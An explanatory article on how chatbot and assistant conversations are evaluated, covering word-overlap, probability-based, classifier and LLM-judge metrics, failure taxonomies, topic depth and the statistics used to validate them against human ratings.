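# Dialogue evaluation metrics and taxonomies of dialogue failure

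## What is a dialogue metric, and what counts as a dialogue failure?

A dialogue metric is a procedure that turns a conversation with a machine, or a single reply in it, into a number meant to reflect quality. A dialogue failure is an identifiable problem in a conversation, such as a contradiction or an ignored request. Researchers and developers use both to judge chatbots and AI assistants, but a reply's score may not reflect whether it contains a failure.

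In an invented example, a user planning a dinner mentions in her first message that one guest is allergic to peanuts. She and the assistant settle the date and the budget, and several messages later she asks for a main course she can cook the day before. The assistant suggests chicken satay, explains how to marinate the meat overnight, and adds a recipe for peanut sauce. This meal could put the guest in hospital. But a rater scoring the reply from 1 to 5 for language and for relevance to her last message could reasonably give it two fives, because the English is faultless and the dish is the kind she asked for.

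Each of the two fives is a quality score, a position on a scale. "Ignored a constraint that the user had stated" is a failure label, a judgment that a particular thing happened at a particular place. Averaging scores can hide a failure. If 99 replies earn a 5 and a more careful rater gives the satay reply a 2, the mean is still 4.97. A list of failure labels would contain one entry, which a developer could look up and read.

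Some evaluations have long collected both overall scores and labels for specific failures. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building "socialbots" that make small talk, users rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much they would like to speak with the bot again. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that annotators also read about 15,000 of the conversations from the beginning and answered yes-or-no questions about each turn, such as whether the response was incorrect.

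### The basic terms

A turn is one message by one speaker. The textbook chapter *Conversation and its Structure* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) similarly defines it as a single contribution by a speaker. An exchange is a user message and the model's reply. Usage varies, which affects counts. In *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018), a "turn" is a user utterance plus the bot's response, so ten turns are twenty messages.

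Task-oriented dialogue has a fixed job to finish, such as booking a flight, while open-domain dialogue has no set goal. In *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) treat question answering as a third class. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* that task-oriented systems are easier to evaluate because an evaluator can check whether the system completed the task. An open-domain conversation, such as a chat about films, has no comparable outcome to check.

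Dialogue metrics commonly measure three qualities. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a reply's wording is, regardless of whether the reply is correct. Coherence is how well a reply fits the conversation so far. Topic depth is the average number of consecutive exchanges a conversation spends on one topic.

Names for dialogue qualities are not standardised, so two papers can both report "coherence" but measure different things. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, found 21 differently worded qualities that human raters had to judge across 20 papers on open-domain systems, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. One paper used "consistency" to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found the same confusion in a review of 122 studies. They separate the construct,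 which is the quality an evaluator cares about, from its operationalisation, which is the procedure that produces the number.

A failure taxonomy is a set of defined failure types with rules for deciding which type a case belongs to. A failure rate is the share of turns, or of conversations, that show a given type, so a report must state which unit it uses. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a simulated user puts a vague request to an assistant equipped with software tools and then makes two follow-up requests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of the requests but resolved all three in only 39.8% of the conversations. The failure rate for the same runs is therefore about 30% per request or about 60% per conversation.

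### Why conversations are hard to score

Unlike an arithmetic problem, a conversation has no answer key, because many different replies would be acceptable. A reply to the dinner planner could have suggested lasagne, suggested lentil stew, or asked about the size of her oven, and these replies would have almost no words in common. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, call this the one-to-many nature of dialogue and conclude that no practical set of prepared answers can cover the good replies.

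The other difficulty is that many errors can be recognized only by someone who knows the earlier turns. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a telephone call in which a client tells a travel agent, "I'll take the 5ish flight on the night before on the 11th." The sentence makes sense only to someone who has heard about her meeting on the 12th and the list of departures. If the agent had then confirmed a flight to Portland, the confirmation would have sounded normal to anyone who didn't remember that the client had said Seattle.

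Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how annotators judge responses without that memory. They had crowdworkers judge the same system responses, taken from 40 conversations about film recommendations, with none, part or all of the earlier context. Workers who saw no context called more of the responses relevant. Siro and colleagues suggest that people tend to give the system the benefit of the doubt when they have no grounds for an objection, so cutting the context skews judgements in the system's favour.

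Yet much human evaluation has used short excerpts. In what Finch and Choi call static evaluation, a system adds a single reply to a conversation between two people, and an outside rater judges that reply. Repetition, self-contradiction and memory failures rarely appear because the system produces only one turn.

In newer tests, the label itself depends on earlier turns. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scatters constraints across a conversation and checks whether the final reply meets all of them. On the tasks checked by programs, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4%. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, and that the difficulty came mainly from having to satisfy several at once. An error in a long conversation can be hard for a rater to notice even when the length did not cause it.

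### Who or what does the judging

Judgements of dialogue come from automatic metrics, from people, or from other language models.

An automatic metric is a formula or a small trained model that anyone can run on thousands of replies with little time or money. A reference-based metric compares a reply with one or more replies written in advance, usually by counting shared words, so it is subject to the one-to-many problem. A reference-free metric uses only the conversation, for instance by estimating how probable the reply is in its context.

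Human raters usually give a Likert rating, a mark on a short ordered scale such as 1 to 5, but they may instead compare two replies or two whole conversations and pick the better one. They may be outsiders who read a transcript, which Finch and Choi call static evaluation, or the people who held the conversation, which they call interactive evaluation. Of the 20 papers they surveyed, 17 used automatic metrics, 16 used static human evaluation, and only 2 had the raters talk to the system. The papers also used different scales, even for the same quality. Some rated fluency from 0 to 2, and another rated it from 1 to 10. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five ways of collecting crowdworkers' judgements and found that the best method depended on which models they were comparing.

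An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare other models' replies. Strictly speaking, it is also an automatic, reference-free metric, but researchers usually treat it separately because a written instruction can make it assess almost any quality. LLM judges also introduce their own errors. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) asked several models which of two conversations had been more successful, and two of the models picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. When the judges scored conversations individually from 0 to 10, each used the scale differently, so scores from different judges were not directly comparable.

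### Checking a metric against people

To validate a metric, researchers collect human ratings for a set of replies, conversations or systems, run the metric on the same set, and compute how closely the two sets of numbers go together. The usual statistic is a correlation. The most common form for ordered ratings is Spearman's rank correlation, written rho, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order they produce. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for exactly the reverse. When there are no ties among *n* items, the formula is

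rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Suppose a metric ranks four chatbots A, B, C, D, and human raters rank them B, A, C, D. A and B are each one place off, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

*ToolTurns* supplies a real case, though it compares a quality score with task success rather than with human ratings. An LLM judge graded each conversation for qualities such as consistency, relevance and efficiency, and also decided for each request whether the user had got what she needed. The two sets of results put the nine models in these orders:

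| Model | Rank by quality score | Rank by task success | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 92, so rho is 1 − 552/720, or 0.23. The model with the best quality score was the second worst at resolving requests. The same judge model produced both columns, so the gap comes from the question it was given. But with only nine models, a single one can change rho a lot. GPT-5.4-mini alone accounts for more than half of the 92, and rho for the other eight would be 0.64.

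Researchers can also validate a metric one conversation at a time, which gives many more data points but is often harder. Züfle and colleagues tested their judges on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, using the speakers' own survey answers as the standard. The two best judges had correlations (rho) of 0.32 and 0.28 with those answers. They could usually distinguish very successful conversations from very unsuccessful ones, but did much worse on the many in between.

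A good correlation with human ratings shows at most that a metric ranks things as the raters did. Mehri and colleagues warn that the ratings may themselves be unreliable, and that a metric with a low correlation isn't necessarily bad, since it may be measuring some other aspect of quality. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, observe that word-overlap metrics, trained metrics, LLM judges and crowd votes all rest on human judgement, so "quality" has come to mean agreement with human preference. They instead compared quality scores with whether the customer bought. In 60 sales conversations held by human agents of a Chinese matchmaking service, the overall quality score had a correlation of 0.27 with purchase, while the score for remembering what the customer had said had almost none (0.02). The sample is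 small and comes from one unusual trade, and a sale is not the same as a good conversation, but the result does show that a quality can matter to raters and make no visible difference to a given outcome.

### Agreement on labels

To measure whether two annotators apply a label in the same way, researchers start with raw agreement, the share of cases on which both give the same answer, and then correct it for chance. Correlation is the wrong tool for this because a rater who marks every reply exactly one point below a colleague has a rank correlation of 1 with her, even though the two never give the same mark.

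The correction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose two annotators each read 100 replies and each flag 10 as contradictions, but only 4 of the flagged replies are the same. They also agree that 84 replies are fine, so their raw agreement is 88%, which sounds excellent. Two people who flagged 10 replies each at random would agree on about 82% of the cases (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

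kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Braggaar and colleagues had two people decide which papers belonged in their review, and the two disagreed on 13 of 64. Their raw agreement was 80%, but their kappa was 0.49, which Braggaar and colleagues call moderate.

Kappa also depends on what the annotators can see. In the film study by Siro and colleagues, agreement on relevance rose from 0.53 with no earlier context to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Agreement on usefulness, for which annotators could also read the user's next message, rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with some context but fell to 0.56 with all of it. For *ToolTurns*, Gholami and colleagues compared their LLM judge with human annotators and got a kappa of 0.68 on whether a request had succeeded. For the graded qualities they used a weighted kappa,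 which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, and got 0.53. Agreement on a single overall rating can be very low. When an expert re-rated 100 Alexa Prize conversations, Finch and Choi found a kappa of 0.13 between the expert's ratings and those of the users who had taken part.

### From scripted chatbots to general assistants

The systems under evaluation have changed a great deal, which affects how older results should be read. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, used hand-written rules to turn the user's sentences into questions (Jurafsky and Martin, *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, 2025). The neural chatbots and socialbots of the 2010s often wandered off the subject or produced awkward sentences, so it made sense to score them for relevance and fluency. Assistants such as ChatGPT hold long open conversations and carry out tasks within them, which blurs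 the old division between open-domain and task-oriented systems. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie found that dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 were generally fluent and relevant, and that the recurring problems were in coherence and common sense. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) criticizes many of the datasets used to validate metrics because they often contain the output of weak, outdated chatbots. A metric that separated good from bad socialbots in 2018 may have done so largely by catching broken sentences, which current assistants seldom write.

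## How are fluency, coherence and topic depth scored?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers commonly score fluency and coherence by giving a language model the conversation and written grading instructions. Earlier methods compared a reply with a prepared answer, or calculated a score from the probabilities that a smaller language model assigned to words. Those methods are now mostly out of use, but much of the published evidence on dialogue metrics is based on them. To score topic depth, researchers use a classifier to label the subject of every message, then calculate a simple count based on those labels.

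### Word overlap

BLEU is a reference-based metric that scores a reply by how many of its words and short phrases also occur in the reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *Bleu* (2002) for machine translation, where two good translations of a sentence usually share many words. Dialogue researchers later adopted it.

The calculation starts with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length *n*, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also appear in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts no more often than it occurs in the reference. Otherwise a reply consisting of "the the the" would get full marks against any reference with enough words and a single "the" in it. BLEU-N is the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths 1 to N, multiplied by a brevity penalty *b*:

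BLEU-N = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/N)

The brevity penalty keeps very short replies from scoring well. It is 1 when the reply is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when the reply is shorter, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the reply in words.

Suppose the reference for the dinner planner's request is "I would bake a vegetable lasagne the day before", and the assistant writes "I would make a lentil stew the day before". Six of the reply's nine words occur in the reference, so *p*₁ is 6/9. Three of its eight pairs of adjacent words also occur there ("I would", "the day", "day before"), so *p*₂ is 3/8. The lengths are equal, so *b* is 1, and BLEU-2 is the square root of 6/9 × 3/8, which is 0.5. BLEU-4, the most common version, is 0 because no run of four words matches. Both scores stay the same if the assistant suggests "chicken satay" instead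 of "lentil stew", even though satay is usually served with peanut sauce and one of the guests is allergic to peanuts.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether scores of this kind agree with human judgement. In one example, someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and suggests something active instead, while the model's reply welcomes it and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

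For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and gathered five possible next replies to each. One reply was a random line from elsewhere in the data, three came from dialogue models, and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate the replies were from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. On the Twitter replies, BLEU-2 had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the ratings and BLEU-4 had 0.34. On the Ubuntu replies, none of the nine metrics they tried had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Disagreement among the volunteers doesn't explain these weak correlations, because when the researchers split them into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation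 of about 0.95 with each other.

Even the 0.36 correlation overstates how well BLEU agrees with human ratings. It fell to 0.20 after Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", so part of the agreement had come from text that carries little meaning. BLEU-4 was near zero for all but four replies, and its correlation came from a technical adjustment that gives a tiny credit for shorter matches. BLEU was also sensitive to length. BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.10 for the others, while the human ratings of the two groups hardly differed (2.66 and 2.57).

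Three of the nine metrics compare word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, so that "film" can count as close to "movie". These three did no better, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter. But they did show clear and statistically significant differences between dialogue models, so a researcher who looked only at those differences could easily have concluded that the metrics measured quality.

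The experiment used only 100 replies per collection and one reference per conversation. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better in narrow tasks, such as turning a fixed set of facts into a sentence, where fewer wordings are acceptable. Word overlap also did poorly in later work on open-domain chat. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, tested a nonsense "reply" made of the ten most common tokens in a dataset, beginning with a full stop, "i" and "the". It scored 25.6 on F-1, a word-overlap metric, while a trained dialogue model scored 22.0.

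### Fluency from word probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If the tokens of a reply were all fairly probable, the wording is probably normal English. Perplexity turns this idea into a number. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, it is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/N).

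If a reply has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. The model's uncertainty at each step was roughly that of choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the second token were an error with a probability of only 0.002 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 0.0001 and the perplexity would rise to 10. The name of an unfamiliar regional dish could raise it just as much, because perplexity measures how expected the wording is, and expected wording is usually, but not always, grammatical.

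Researchers have used the term "perplexity" for two different measurements. In one, they run the chatbot itself over recorded human conversations and compute how well it predicts what people said. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) lists this measure alongside BLEU as a metric then in use. It evaluates the system but doesn't score the individual replies the system writes. Liu and colleagues left it out of their experiment for that reason, and because it cannot be computed for chatbots that pick stored replies instead of generating new ones. According to Mehri and colleagues, the developers of Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, suggested that perplexity might stand in for human judgements of how sensible and specific a bot's replies are.

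The other measurement uses a separate language model to score the fluency of a finished reply. USR, Mehri and Eskenazi's metric, includes a variant of this. They took RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on the kind of conversation they wanted to evaluate. The program hides the words of a reply one at a time, uses the model to compute each hidden word's probability from everything before and after it, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. For the four probabilities above, the sum is ln 0.01, or −4.6. Unlike perplexity, the sum isn't adjusted for length, so a long reply tends to score as less fluent than a short one.

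On replies from Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations about subjects such as sport and film, this score had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human ratings of naturalness. On PersonaChat, where speakers play a character with a few given traits, its correlation with ratings of understandability was only 0.12. Most PersonaChat replies were easy to understand, so there was little variation for a fluency score to measure. The same is now true of most assistants' replies.

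### Coherence from real and random replies

The central component of USR scores coherence with a classifier trained on pairs of a conversation and a reply. In some pairs the reply is the one that really followed, and in the others it is a random line from elsewhere in the dataset. The classifier learns to tell them apart, and nobody has to label anything by hand. Its score for a new reply *r* to a context *x* is its estimate of

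P(*r* is the real reply | *x*, *r*).

This also penalises bland replies. Suppose "That's great!" appears 300 times in the training data as a real reply and 300 times as a random one. With no other information, a classifier's best estimate is 300/600, or 0.5. A remark about a particular film, which might fit one conversation and hardly any other, can score near 1 where it fits and near 0 elsewhere.

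USR combines the classifier's scores with the fluency score. Mehri and Eskenazi set the weights with a regression fitted to human ratings, so the combined score depends on human labels even though its components don't. To test USR, they had dialogue researchers rate replies to 60 conversations each from Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. On Topical-Chat, USR's rank correlation with the overall ratings was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for BLEU-4. On PersonaChat it was 0.47, slightly below the 0.48 for the classifier alone.

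They also report a perfect correlation of 1.0 when USR ranks whole systems. The small number of systems makes this result less impressive. There were five on Topical-Chat and four on PersonaChat, including one person in each group. Four of the five on Topical-Chat were the same model with different settings for choosing words. A random ranking of four systems would be perfect one time in 24.

A classifier of this type learns what a plausible next reply looks like. Its training does little to help it detect contradictions with something said ten messages earlier, because the random lines it learns to reject are usually wrong in much more obvious ways.

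### Coherence from likely follow-up remarks

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, tried a different approach the same year. People often comment on what they have just heard, so a language model trained on conversations should find "That's really boring" a more probable next message after a boring reply than after an interesting one. Their metric, FED, uses DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million conversation-like threads from the website Reddit. For each of 18 qualities, such as interesting, relevant or coherent, they wrote up to four positive follow-up remarks and up to four negative ones. With *D* for the log-probability that DialoGPT assigns to a remark after the context *c* and the reply *r*, the score is

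FED = sum of *D*(*c* + *r*, positive remark) − sum of *D*(*c* + *r*, negative remark).

Suppose there is one positive remark, "Wow! Very interesting", and one negative remark, "That's really boring". If their log-probabilities after a reply are −12 and −15, the reply scores −12 − (−15) = 3. If they are −14 and −13 after another reply, that reply scores −1. To score a whole conversation, the program puts the remarks after the entire conversation instead of after one reply.

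FED was tested on 124 conversations in which people talked to Meena, to an older chatbot called Mitsuku, or to another person. Its best correlations with annotators' ratings of overall quality were 0.21 for a single reply and 0.44 for a whole conversation. FED did best on whether the system discussed topics in depth (up to 0.52) and whether a reply was interesting (up to 0.43). It did much worse on coherence (0.25), correctness (0.13) and whether the system gave consistent information throughout the conversation (up to 0.12).

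Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the weak results to Reddit, where threads have many participants and people rarely point out that a comment contradicts an earlier one. Another possible reason is that the data contained few inconsistent conversations, which lowers a correlation. Annotators found Meena consistent in 95% of cases and the human speakers in 98%. Either way, a high FED score is poor evidence that a bot has not contradicted itself.

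Whether annotators judge single replies or whole conversations can change which speaker scores higher. Annotators rated Meena's single replies higher overall than the human speakers' replies (4.19 against 3.85 out of 5), but they rated the humans higher on whole conversations (4.60 against 4.11).

### Rubric prompts and G-Eval

An LLM judge scores a conversation using written instructions, called a rubric prompt, instead of a specially built classifier. The prompt contains the task, a definition of the quality, the scale, the conversation and a request for a score. To score another quality, a researcher only has to change the definition.

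*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) added two refinements. The judge first writes its own evaluation steps from the definition, which then go into the prompt for every item to be graded. For the coherence of a news summary, GPT-4's steps were to read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.

The other refinement concerns the mark. Judges nearly always give whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and often give the same one, such as 3, to most of the texts. That produces many ties. G-Eval therefore uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible mark *s*, and computes the weighted average:

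score = sum of *p*(*s*) × *s*.

Suppose the judge gives one reply a 60% chance of a 3, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. Its score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5. Another reply has a 10% chance of a 2, a 70% chance of a 3 and a 20% chance of a 4, so its score is 3.1. Without the weighting, both would have received a 3. The version of GPT-4 available at the time did not provide its probabilities, so Liu, Iter and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and estimated them from how often each score appeared. If the 20 runs produced twelve 3s, six 4s and two 5s, the score would also be 3.5.

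The G-Eval paper tests its metric on the Topical-Chat ratings collected for USR, so the two metrics can be compared directly. The numbers are rank correlations with the human ratings of individual replies. "Naturalness" is the quality closest to fluency, and "groundedness" is whether the reply uses a fact supplied with the conversation.

| Metric | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
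|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.175 | 0.235 | 0.316 | 0.310 |
| USR | 0.325 | 0.377 | 0.465 | 0.447 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 |

That is a large improvement, but the test was not hard. A small model wrote the machine replies, which annotators rated below 3 out of 5 on average, and people wrote the rest. GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4, which led Liu, Iter and colleagues to call the benchmark relatively easy. G-Eval's refinements also contributed little. On a set of news summaries, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.514, compared with 0.502 without the probability weighting and 0.500 without the generated steps, so most of the gain over older metrics came from the stronger model.

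Liu, Iter and colleagues also found that GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher on average than summaries by professional writers, even when human judges had preferred the writers' summaries. They warned that training a model on such scores could reinforce the judging model's biases.

### Pairwise comparison and MT-Bench

A judge can also read two replies to the same message and say which is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied both formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 pairs of questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and roleplay, and the second question in each pair builds on the first. For example, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the assistant to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues call each question and its answer a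 "turn", so an MT-Bench conversation has two turns.

For single-answer grading, the judge is prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a mark from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench score is the mean of the 160 marks. "Depth" here means how thorough one answer is, not topic depth. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that combining such different qualities into one number loses information. An answer marked 7 may have lost points for a wrong fact or for dull prose, and only the judge's explanation would show which.

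For pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Because judges tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, the program asks twice, reversing the order the second time, and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. Suppose the judge compares assistants A and B on ten questions. It picks A in both orders on five questions, B in both orders on two, and a different assistant in each order on the other three. A has five wins, B has two and three are ties, so A's win rate excluding ties is 5/7, or 71%. When Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and the first version of Claude in 24%.

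The judge's scores also depend on how much of the conversation it sees. When Zheng and colleagues put the two exchanges into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answer that the second question referred to. They got better results by showing it the whole conversation in one prompt and telling it to focus on the second question.

To check GPT-4 as a judge, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result did a lot to make LLM judges respectable. It is more modest with ties included, when the figures for the first question are 66% and 63%, and chance agreement is 33%. Agreement also rose from 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Many of the pairs were unequal because the six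 models ranged from GPT-4 to the original LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

Judges were also unreliable on problems with a definite answer. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it solved correctly when asked separately. When it first solved the question itself and was given that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes a similar step in the judge for Arena-Hard, a later benchmark, which writes its own answer before comparing two others. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), the judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, which avoids comparing every pair of models.

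### What researchers use now

Both formats were in use in 2025 and 2026. In *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4 graded conversations with AI therapists for empathy, logical coherence and guidance, and also compared the therapists in pairs, with two human psychotherapists as a check. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a judge prompt that requires two scores and lists criteria very close to those of MT-Bench. *ToolTurns* (2026) also used an LLM judge. *FairJudge* (2026) calls LLM judging a practical approach to evaluation and to training models on preferences, and counts MT-Bench among the frameworks that established it.

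MT-Bench's procedure has lasted better than its questions. GPT-4 already averaged 8.99 out of 10 on them in 2023, which left little room to show that any later model was better. There is less evidence that people still use G-Eval's probability weighting. *AutoMetrics* (2025) cites the G-Eval paper, but many researchers cite it only as an early example of an LLM judge. BLEU and USR were already just baselines when G-Eval appeared.

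### Topic depth

Fenfei Guo and colleagues defined topic depth in *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, on the assumption that a socialbot is more enjoyable to talk to if it can stay on a subject for a long time. They label the topic of every message, find the stretches that stay on one topic, and average their lengths, without having a human or machine rate the conversation.

The labels come from a classifier called a deep averaging network. It represents each word as an embedding, averages the embeddings of all the words in a message, and passes the average through a small neural network that outputs a probability for each topic. For a message of *L* words with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*_L, the average is

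*s* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_L) / *L*.

Averaging discards word order. Guo and colleagues wanted this because their training data was mostly questions, and a classifier that used sentence structure might have failed on statements and greetings. They trained one version on about 5 million questions and another on 750,000 requests to Alexa, and for each message used whichever version had the higher confidence score. The labels include topics such as music, politics and sport, as well as "phatic" for small talk with no topic, such as "thanks" or "how are you".

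For the second step, Guo and colleagues look for exchanges in which the user's message and the bot's reply both belong to the same topic. A phatic message does not count as a change of topic, since it can be taken as a comment on whatever the two are discussing. A sub-conversation is a series of at least two consecutive exchanges on the same topic, and its length is the number of exchanges in it. If a conversation has *m* sub-conversations with lengths *l*₁ to *l*ₘ, its average topic depth is

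*D* = (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₘ) / *m*.

The depth of a bot is the average length of all the sub-conversations it has had.

The paper's example is a conversation of four exchanges. In the first, the user proposes talking about music and the bot asks for a favourite musician. In the second, the user names Bob Dylan and the bot describes him. In the third, the user only says "Cool", which the classifier labels as phatic, and the bot offers to say more about Dylan. In the fourth, the user declines and asks to talk about politics instead, and the bot brings up news about Donald Trump. The first three exchanges form a sub-conversation about music of length 3. The fourth is on its own, so it doesn't count as a sub-conversation. With only one sub-conversation (*m* = 1), the average depth is 3/1 = 3.

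If the user and the bot had discussed politics for one more exchange, they would have added a second sub-conversation of length 2, and the average depth would have dropped to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The depth would have fallen even though the conversation was longer and covered two subjects properly. A topic that the user abandons after a single exchange doesn't affect the average. A bot could therefore raise ten subjects in a row that bore its users and still keep a respectable depth, as long as it occasionally raised one they liked.

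The result also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The classifier was right on 82.4% of test questions sorted into 26 topics and on 77.3% of test requests to Alexa. The Alexa requests included a great many easy phatic messages. Without them, accuracy was 64.8%, and for literature it was 41.9%. Its accuracy on the Alexa Prize conversations is unknown because nobody had labelled their topics. If the classifier mislabels the middle one of five consecutive exchanges about music, that single error splits a sub-conversation of length 5 into two of length 2.

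### How topic depth compares with user ratings

Guo and colleagues applied the method to tens of thousands of conversations that users had with 15 Alexa Prize socialbots over one month. Users' ratings of the same bot varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 on a five-point scale, so they compared averages for whole bots. As a yardstick they used the response error rate, the share of a bot's turns in which human annotators found the response incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. If annotators read 120 replies and object to 30, the rate is 25%. These are the rank correlations with the average user rating:

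| Measure | Rank correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|
| Response error rate | −0.717 |
| Average topic depth | 0.707 |
| Average conversation length | 0.575 |

Across bots, ratings correlated negatively with errors and positively with topic depth, to almost the same degree. This is a strong result for topic depth, which needs no annotators once the classifier exists. Guo and colleagues also conclude that depth is a better guide to satisfaction than length. The evidence for this is weaker, since a rough 95% confidence interval for depth's correlation of 0.707 across 15 bots runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, and length's correlation of 0.575 is well within that range. Depth may also be partly a result of satisfaction rather than its cause, because users who are enjoying a conversation tend to stay on the subject.

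Guo and colleagues also measured how much each bot repeated itself. An extended version of the classifier picks out the two words in each message that best indicate its topic, such as "game" and "braves" in a question about the Atlanta Braves baseball team. A bot's keyword frequency is the average number of times each distinct keyword occurs across all its conversations. Among the six top-ranked bots, the sixth had a frequency of 20.56, and the other five ranged from 6.23 to 12.35. The sixth bot used 904 different keywords about 18,600 times in all, while the second-ranked bot used 3,159 different keywords about 19,700 times.

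User ratings barely reflected this repetition. The repetitive bot averaged 3.13 stars, within the range of 3.06 to 3.51 for the other five and slightly above the fourth-ranked bot, whose keyword frequency was 8.86. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the competition's rules. Alexa connected each user to a random bot, so most people talked to a given bot only a few times and, unlike a daily user, had no chance to notice that it told everyone the same things.

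### The wider Alexa Prize framework

Venkatesh and colleagues describe a scheme for comparing the socialbots that covered topic depth, user experience, engagement, coherence, the range of subjects a bot could handle, and the diversity of its topics. User experience was rated by people who had talked to the same bot at least twice. Engagement was measured by the length of conversations and by engagement ratings from more than 2,000 recruited users. For coherence, Venkatesh and colleagues used the response error rate, which is broader than coherence because it also counts replies that are coherent but factually wrong.

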